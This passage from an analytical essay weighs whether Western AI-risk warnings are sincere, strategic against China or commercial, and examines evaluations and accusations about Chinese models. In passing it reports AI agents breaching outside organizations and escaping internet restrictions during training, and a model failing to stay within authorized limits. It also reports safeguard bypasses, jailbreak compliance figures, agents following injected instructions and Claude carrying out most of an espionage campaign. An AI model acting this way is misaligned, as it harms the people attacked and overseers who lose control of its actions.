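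Several of these scientists advise the government, so even a small group can have considerable influence if it listens to them. Xue's committee wrote human control into its norms in September 2021, and two years later Xi's initiative used almost the same words. Gao and his co-authors warned of an "intelligence explosion" in 2021. *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, used the same term in November 2026 for a development in which AI might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it for the journal's own opinion and that it did not call for slowing down. The term is also common in Western writing, so the editors may not have taken it from Gao.

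Officials who listen to Yao and Xue also hear from people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a transformative solution to China's economic troubles. These advisers promise the growth that every official wants, while the scientists offer protection from something that has not yet happened in China. A scientist's seat on a committee therefore shows that the government can hear the warning, but it is weaker evidence that the government will act on it.

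Even a decision that seems to reflect the scientists' influence may have another cause. In the summer of 2026, the media reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether officials feared that the models would escape human control or that Chinese know-how would leak abroad.

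## What Western words and actions show about motive

Amodei's Chinese critics inferred his motives mainly from what he wrote. The actions of Western governments, companies and scientists also provide some evidence of why they warn about AI. Some of these actions fit the suspicions well and others poorly, but many would be about equally likely whatever the motive.

### Three hypotheses

The hypothesis of sincere concern is that people warn because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. If it is true, we would expect them to have spoken up before they had anything to gain by it, to ask for restraint at home as well as abroad, and to be willing to lose money or influence.

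According to the national-strategy hypothesis, people warn about AI to hold China back. If that is true, one would expect the warnings to have begun once China became a serious competitor, the proposed remedies to burden China and spare the United States, and Washington to cite the danger of runaway AI when it restricts China.

If commercial interest explains the warnings, we would expect companies to back rules that hurt their competitors, fight rules that cost them money, and keep promises to be careful only as long as doing so costs them little money.

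The same person can have more than one of these motives. Evidence helps to distinguish between two motives only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much it helps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who only wanted to contain China would support chip controls, as would 60% of people who sincerely feared AI. Learning that someone supports the controls would then multiply the odds that their motive is containment rather than sincere fear by just 1.5.

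The United States plainly wants to hold back Chinese AI, but a motive for restricting China is different from a motive for warning about AI. The national strategy hypothesis is true only if the warnings are also part of the effort to hold China back.

### The US government

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race began in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the United States was not prepared. It asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

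The Biden administration introduced export controls on 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer. Officials would normally refuse licences to send equipment to Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips, and Americans now needed permission to help such factories.

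In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said that China was using these technologies to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to make military decisions faster, and to abuse human rights. One added that China wanted to lead the world in AI and was using its supercomputers to monitor its own citizens. They did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis of national strategy, because if the warnings were a pretext for the controls, Washington had an obvious opportunity to use them.

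The administration may have had reasons for the controls beyond the official ones. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had worked at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI was imminent and that whichever country built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters concluded in January 2025 that the administration had calculated every move to keep China from building AGI first.

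A Chinese critic can therefore say with some justification that people who worried about AI catastrophe helped build the containment policy. But Matheny's time at Oxford suggests he did not adopt the worry for the sake of the policy.

The Trump administration kept talking about a race but dropped much of the fear of AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to having China make its own. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on worldwide exports of AI technology because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bengio, Hinton and Amodei went on warning about AI while American policy on selling chips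 to China changed a good deal with the president, which is hard to explain if the warnings exist to serve that policy.

In June 2026 the administration restricted AI models themselves. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

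The order was a poor way to keep American technology from China, though it may look to Beijing like another attempt to do that. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, so most of the foreigners who lost access must have lived in other countries or worked in the United States. If Anthropic's tests were sound, China also already had a model with the skill in question. Worry about hackers explains the order at least as well, but it doesn't explain the order's breadth, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

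When Just Security examined the order, the government had not published its text or its reasons, and some observers suspected that the real target was Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier that year. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce". The company and the government would probably not have needed a truce if they had been carrying out a joint plan against China.

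Trump's attack on the slowdown in September is further evidence against a joint plan. The experts in the Global Times saw containment on both sides of that argument, and they may well be right about the aim. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as proof of the same plan, nothing an American says about the pace of AI could count against it. The weaker claim that many Americans who disagree about AI still want to stay ahead of China is true, and it doesn't require them to be working together.

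### The companies

American technology companies have long cited competition with China when asking for public money and lighter rules. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

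Transformer traces the same argument through later campaigns. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan. It cited competition with China in every proposal, including requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data.

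Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). He attributes it to governments as well as companies, particularly in China and the United States. Supporters of a ten-year US moratorium on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it never became law.

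This lobbying is the best evidence that companies talk about danger for profit. But they were warning about China, and several of their campaigns opposed the kind of safety rules that people who fear AI have requested. Chinese critics suspect Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI to get rules passed, whereas Andreessen Horowitz and others played up the danger of China to stop them. Altman is the hardest to judge, because he signed the statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, and less than two years later his company was asking for lighter rules so that America could beat China.

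The companies also disagree about chip exports to China. Anthropic supported export controls, but Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called them "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted stricter ones.

Anthropic has also turned away Chinese business. Its terms already prohibited use in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred any business more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever that business operated. TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions.

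A company interested only in this year's sales would not have done that, but a company might have done it to protect later sales. Anthropic itself gave a reason of this kind, saying that Chinese companies could use distillation to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

Most of its other reasons were about national security. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and Anthropic did not want its models to end up helping China's military. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive gave the Financial Times the same explanation. Anthropic's announcement said that the safety and security of AI development required a "collective commitment to preventing its misuse by authoritarian adversaries", and that AI should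 serve "US and allied strategic interests". It did not mention loss of control. Readers who suspect that "safety" is another word for containment can quote this language as strong support. The ban shows that Anthropic wants to hold China back, which Amodei has said openly, but it gives little reason to doubt that he also fears AI.

Anthropic's safety policy is a better test of that fear. From 2023 the company implied that it would stop training or releasing a model if it could not keep the risks acceptably low, but it dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if all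 its close competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It does not promise to wait if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind.

Anthropic argued that when a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This resembles the limit that Amodei set on a slowdown in September. But the appendix that sets out the commitments does not mention China. OpenAI or Google could end Anthropic's lead as easily as DeepSeek could, so the policy seems to reflect a company's caution more than a national strategy.

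Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, point out that the old promise was weaker than it sounded. A footnote had always allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and, from the second version, whenever a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They were still sorry to lose the promise, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious.

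The new policy counts somewhat against Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic dropped the promise before a competitor's conduct had tested it, roughly as one would expect of a company guarding its business. However, someone truly afraid of what a careless competitor might build could make the same change.

American companies did pause some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during tests, announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several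 weeks.

These pauses delayed American work and placed no restriction on China, so they are hard to explain as national strategy. They are consistent with sincere concern, but also with ordinary prudence, since a company whose software has just attacked outsiders must consider lawsuits and regulators. The first pause lasted only two weeks, less than a tenth of the six- or seven-month lead that ChinaTalk attributes to American developers, so OpenAI risked little by waiting.

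OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Withholding a model can be good advertising, as Fudan University's analysts said of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic sold selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI cannot earn anything from a shelved model.

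Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his equity had vested, according to NDTV, giving it up while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A wish for fame might explain his post warning of human extinction, but loyalty to Anthropic's business or to Washington's strategy could not, because he embarrassed the company and did nothing to help the strategy. His example is some evidence for his claim that people inside the laboratories believe what they say, but it is weaker evidence about the executives, who have kept their shares.

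### Independent scientists

Scientists were warning about machines that people could not control long before anyone in Washington worried about Chinese AI. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for people to interfere, so they had better be sure they had given it the right purpose. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. China had very few computers at the time, and neither man had an AI product to sell.

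These early warnings show that American strategists and companies did not invent the fear of losing control, though some people who repeat it today could still be using a sincere idea for strategic ends. For living scientists, the remedies they propose are better evidence of their motives. Bengio, Hinton and their Chinese co-authors asked large technology companies to spend money on safety, and most of that spending would fall on American companies. The prohibition on superintelligence proposed in 2025 would stop American laboratories first, because they are closest to building it.

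A suspicious reader could still point out that research on AI catastrophe and work on China policy share a funder. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND, two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. The foundation also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder too, as the publication discloses. But Transformer's account of this network does not mention Bengio or Hinton, and a grant to a think tank is not evidence of what an academic believes.

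### The evidence side by side

The table scores how well each of the three hypotheses explains each item. "For" means the item would be clearly more likely if the hypothesis were true, and "neutral" means it would be about as likely either way.

| Who acted | What they did | Sincere concern | National strategy | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Chip controls since October 2022 | Neutral | Weakly for | Neutral |
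| US government | Order of June 2026 against foreign users | Weakly for | Weakly for | Neutral |
| US president | Rejection of a slowdown | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
| Companies | Lobbying on the race with China | Against | Weakly for | For |
| Anthropic | Ban on Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Neutral | For | Weakly against |
| Anthropic | Pausing made conditional on a lead, 2026 | Weakly against | Neutral | Weakly for |
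| OpenAI and Anthropic | Training pauses, 2026 | Weakly for | Against | Weakly against |
| OpenAI | Shelved release, 2026 | For | Against | Weakly against |
| Anthropic researcher | Resignation, 2026 | For | Weakly against | Against |
| Independent scientists | Warnings before 2017 | For | Against | Against |
| Independent scientists | Calls to restrain all developers | For | Against | Against |

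The scores are judgements, and adding up the columns would be a mistake because the items concern different people. Wiener's article is not evidence about Altman, for example, and Trump's dislike of a slowdown doesn't show that Amodei is sincere. The evidence for sincerity is strongest for the independent scientists. The government has a strategy against China but has hardly used the warnings to justify it. The companies have the most mixed motives, and Chinese critics discuss them more than anyone else who issues warnings.

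Many of the items fit more than one hypothesis because the same act can serve several purposes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 in which he described advanced AI as a decisive strategic technology and said the free world's survival was at stake. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The essay may have been meant to advertise the fund, but someone who believed its argument would also have had reason to invest in chips and energy.

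### Fearing AI and wanting to beat China

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, explain how one person can hold both fears. They describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others, and an "extinction doctrine", the view that humanity will lose control of it. The two doctrines involve largely the same expectations about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but differ on whether superintelligence's builders can keep it under control. Anyone unsure about that has reason to hold both fears, and Amadori and colleagues find that many experts hedge across the doctrines in this way.

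Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the first superintelligent system escapes its makers' control. That person will want more time for safety research, to reduce the chance of an escape. They will also want the first such system to be built by a government they trust, because the makers' nationality matters enormously if they keep control of it, though not if it escapes.

Amodei's record fits this description. In 2016, while working at Google, he co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidental harm. Anthropic did not yet exist, and Washington had not begun to talk of an AI race with China. In January 2025 he wrote, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI companies in the democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". His interest in safety therefore predates both motives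 that Chinese critics attribute to him, though it may have changed since he co-founded Anthropic.

The belief that AI will soon advance very fast is also good for business. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction is a reason to invest in those companies, as well as a reason for alarm if the technology is dangerous and a reason to hurry if China might get it. Amodei could sincerely believe the prediction and still have been slower to question it because his company depended on it.

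How people act when their aims conflict reveals more about their motives. A developer may have to hurry to keep its lead when safety calls for delay. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, keeping up takes priority when a careless competitor is close. OpenAI put safety first, at least for one model, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek gave much the same reason as Anthropic for continuing his work. Neither needs a hidden motive to reason this way. But each developer that refuses to be the only one to stop gives the others a reason to refuse too, and all of them can see what their rivals are doing.

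The American government's language has a similar effect. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the opening line made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

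## Warnings aimed at Chinese models and companies

When an American company or agency warns that a Chinese model is unsafe, Chinese readers have reason to doubt it because Washington describes AI as a race and American companies compete with Chinese ones. Outsiders can often check a claim about an existing model, at least if the developer has released its weights, but an accusation based on a company's private records is much harder to check.

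### Amodei's claim about DeepSeek

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would produce information about biological weapons that people could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no scores and did not say which DeepSeek model he meant. Neither company answered TechCrunch's requests for comment, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*.

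Amodei himself said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be by the end of that year or the next. He criticized DeepSeek for not taking precautions before they became necessary.

In the same interview he recommended banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were still legal. He hoped that export controls would give the United States a two-year lead, and that the country could spend perhaps six months of it making its own systems safe. Chinese readers therefore saw the safety claim alongside a call for tighter controls, which helps explain why some bloggers were suspicious of it. A Weibo user quoted by ChinaTalk made the more practical complaint that Claude's blocking already annoyed many people, and such users may see a model that blocks less as the better product.

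Other tests make Amodei's claim plausible. All Global News reports that DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts used by researchers at the American company Cisco, although those prompts did not concern biological weapons. In written answers to a House committee (U.S. Congress, 2025), a respondent apparently from Anthropic wrote that R1 "rarely refused" questions relevant to dangerous national security issues. This does not independently confirm Amodei's claim, and "rarely" is weaker than his original wording.

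A distrustful reader could run a test like Cisco's on R1's published weights, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat Amodei's test from what he said. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the questions secret, since they might help someone build a weapon, but it could have named the model it tested and given the refusal rate without that risk.

Amodei also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He gave up little by saying so, but the statement fits a sincere warning better than an attempt to discredit a competitor, because DeepSeek could have answered the criticism by adopting those methods.

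### Evaluations by the US government

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common way of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulated trials, agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks.

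The US government had an openly strategic purpose in publishing CAISI's results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary" for its Hong Kong readers. Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes the centre as key to its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI also measured things that have little to do with danger, such as what the models cost to use and how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

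The figures on safeguards may still be accurate, and Cisco's result is consistent with them. The centre has also since published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, which suggests that it was not only trying to disparage the company and gives some reason to trust its measurements. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, which suited Lutnick. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, reported that the new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

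The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a well-known public programming test. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78% respectively.

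CAISI keeps PortBench secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. But this also means that a Chinese engineer who suspects CAISI of choosing tasks to suit American models cannot check. The engineer could look instead at CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark, which draws on challenges from an Arizona State University platform. V4 Pro scored 32% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks.

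CAISI went on to examine other Chinese companies' models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, though still behind the leading American models. In July 2026, CAISI called the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), "mixed". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* explains that the model would help develop cyberattacks. The full assessment includes appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistical method, so sceptics have more to examine than they would in a press release.

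The British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST reports that they found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Britain's involvement may not impress Beijing much, since Britain is an American ally, but it means the finding no longer depends on Lutnick's department alone.

Kimi K3 was also much less capable of such attacks than the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in one group of 41 difficult tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the strongest models in the comparison achieved it in 20 on average. The testers were comparing ability and had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public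 versions, so the scores do not show how an American model would behave for an ordinary customer. They do give some support to Chen Yixin's worry about what America's most capable models could do to Chinese infrastructure.

Private auditors can also test Kimi K3, because Moonshot has released its weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested it with and without the provider's filter, alongside two American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. He published his logs, so readers can check the evidence for his conclusions.

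Similar results from a Chinese laboratory would probably persuade more people in Beijing than another American report. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already evaluate models for severe risks, so China has people who could do the work.

### Accusations of distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

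Anthropic acknowledged that developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models. On safety, it argued that a model trained on Claude's answers without permission would probably not keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities would spread without them. It offered no test of that prediction. CAISI's findings do not confirm it either, because a developer can leave out safeguards whether or not it has distilled another company's model.

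Anthropic also used the accusation to defend export controls. Some people had concluded from Chinese progress that the controls were useless. Anthropic replied that much of this progress depended on American models and that large-scale distillation itself required advanced chips. The publication was strategically useful to Anthropic because it answered one of the main arguments against a policy the company had long supported.

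Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories "with high confidence" from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its stated aim in publishing was to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it released only totals and conclusions, not the underlying records. Publishing those records might have exposed customers' data or helped distillers avoid detection, but an auditor accepted by both sides could have examined them privately.

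Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, took Anthropic's figures as given in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first because it is the Chinese AI company Americans know. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for Moonshot and MiniMax together, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully but not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities.

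Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, visited most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic had accused of distillation. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, published on his site Interconnected, Xu (2026) accepts that some of them distil. He argues that independent laboratories are short of good data, while those inside large technology companies can draw on data from other parts of the business. If he is right, the laboratories have a commercial reason to distil and would not need orders from Beijing.

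The US government soon took up the companies' complaint. In a 23 April memorandum, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted the resulting models' abilities would last. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes bills in Congress and a State Department cable instructing American diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

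The Fudan analysis also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to advance safety research. A Chinese reader who suspects that "safety" is a cover for competition could cite this as a strong example, though the companies may sincerely think that copies without safeguards are a safety problem.

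According to MeriTalk, three US security agencies on 8 September accused six companies, Anthropic's original three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. The agencies recognized distillation as a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them calling it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models.

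That goes well beyond Lambert's assessment, although he wrote six months earlier and had only Anthropic's figures. Fudan's analysts object that distillation cannot supply the designs that make DeepSeek's models efficient. Lambert makes the related point that the best models now learn largely by practising on their own outputs, a process nobody can copy from a competitor.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not say that Beijing directed them. Yet according to CyberScoop, they inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Xu's explanation fits the same activity without assuming such a policy.

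The Next Web reports that the agencies named the American models they said each company had targeted. The claims were specific enough to answer, but none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies also advised American developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Chinese customers who read that advice have a new reason to distrust American models, whether or not the distillation claims are true.

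### The commerce ministry's answer

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September 2026 (a date also given in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026), one day after the agencies' accusation and three days before Amodei published his essay. The ministry had made a similar complaint about double standards in late July, when American politicians were threatening sanctions, according to the Romanian news report *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA* in Curierul Național.

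The Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes China's Commerce Ministry, in English, as accusing Washington of "politicizing and weaponizing" a normal technical and commercial practice. The translation in the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* uses the milder "instrumentalizes". In both versions, the ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use to let models learn from one another. It objected to security agencies tying the interests of individual companies to national security, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms.

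The ministry argued both that the American accusation has no basis in fact and that distillation is normal. The second defence would matter most if the Chinese companies had done what they were accused of. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts in the American case, which the general legitimacy of distillation cannot excuse.

Its charge of double standards has some substance. American developers do learn from Chinese models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital cites Thinking Machines, which used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. Fudan's analysts point to Cursor, an American coding tool whose makers built a model on Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after outside developers noticed. They also mention Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case over pirated books. That is a reason to call the company hypocritical, but it isn't evidence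 about what the Chinese laboratories did.

However, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly. Sequoia observes that this gave Western developers a legal way to learn from it, whereas the equivalent use of Claude or GPT is prohibited.

The ministry also said that some American AI companies were abusing their market position by writing "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms into their user agreements. The Trivium China Podcast describes this as a new Chinese argument that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. Anthropic does refuse Chinese customers, so they cannot pay for permission. Lambert also recalls that developers' terms had long prohibited using their models' outputs to train competing models, yet no company had acted against smaller developers. Selective enforcement would support the suspicion that Washington's concern is China's progress. But the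 smaller developers may not have used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a company can object to such accounts without wanting to contain China.

Since then it may have become harder to tell where a model's training data came from. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so developers who distill them no longer need Claude or GPT. A Chinese company could now build a strong model partly by distilling another Chinese company's model, without breaking anyone's terms. If Anthropic is right that distillation strips out safeguards, safeguards could be lost this way too, and the American measures would not prevent it.

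### The espionage report

Anthropic made a more serious accusation on 13 November 2025, when it said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on other organizations. It had detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the operation, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

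A reader can accept the part of the report that matters most for AI safety, that AI can now do most of the work of a spying operation, without accepting that the Chinese state was behind this one. The targeted organizations could confirm that someone had tried to break in, but they could not see how much of the work Claude had done, because Anthropic held those records. The organizations' evidence and Anthropic's records would not necessarily show who employed the hackers.

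A team at Anthropic that investigates misuse of the company's models conducted the inquiry, so Anthropic was both the investigator and the main source of evidence. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, an article on a commercial website, complains that the company published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that would let others look for the same intruders. Security firms such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike usually include these traces in their reports. The website is not an authority on espionage, but its complaint is fair, because without the traces outside specialists cannot compare the intrusion with earlier ones and judge for themselves whether the same group was responsible.

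Anthropic had reasons to publicize the case. It supported the company's recent argument that AI had become useful for cyber operations, and its position that authoritarian governments should not have access to powerful AI. But publicizing it also meant admitting that hackers had used Anthropic's own product despite its safeguards. A company inventing a Chinese threat would more likely have blamed a competitor's model. The admission makes the basic account of misuse easier to believe, but it is not evidence that the Chinese state was involved.

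Governments often keep the evidence for such accusations secret to protect their sources, which makes both Chinese and American accusations hard for outsiders to check. American readers could not see the ministry files behind Chen Yixin's warning that foreign spy agencies were using AI to harvest Chinese data, just as Chinese readers could not see Anthropic's files.

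## What surveys and studies show about Chinese opinion

No published survey or interview study appears to have asked a defined group of Chinese AI experts whether they trust Western safety warnings, or what motives they suspect behind them, so nobody knows how common suspicion of the warnings is. Statements by Xiang Ligang, Liu Shengyu and the commentators in state newspapers show that some people are suspicious and will say so under their own names. But a few dozen quotations can't show whether nearly every Chinese laboratory shares the suspicion or only a minority do.

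Researchers have measured some related things, including whom machine-learning researchers trust, what worries them, and how Chinese students rate the dangers of AI.

### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

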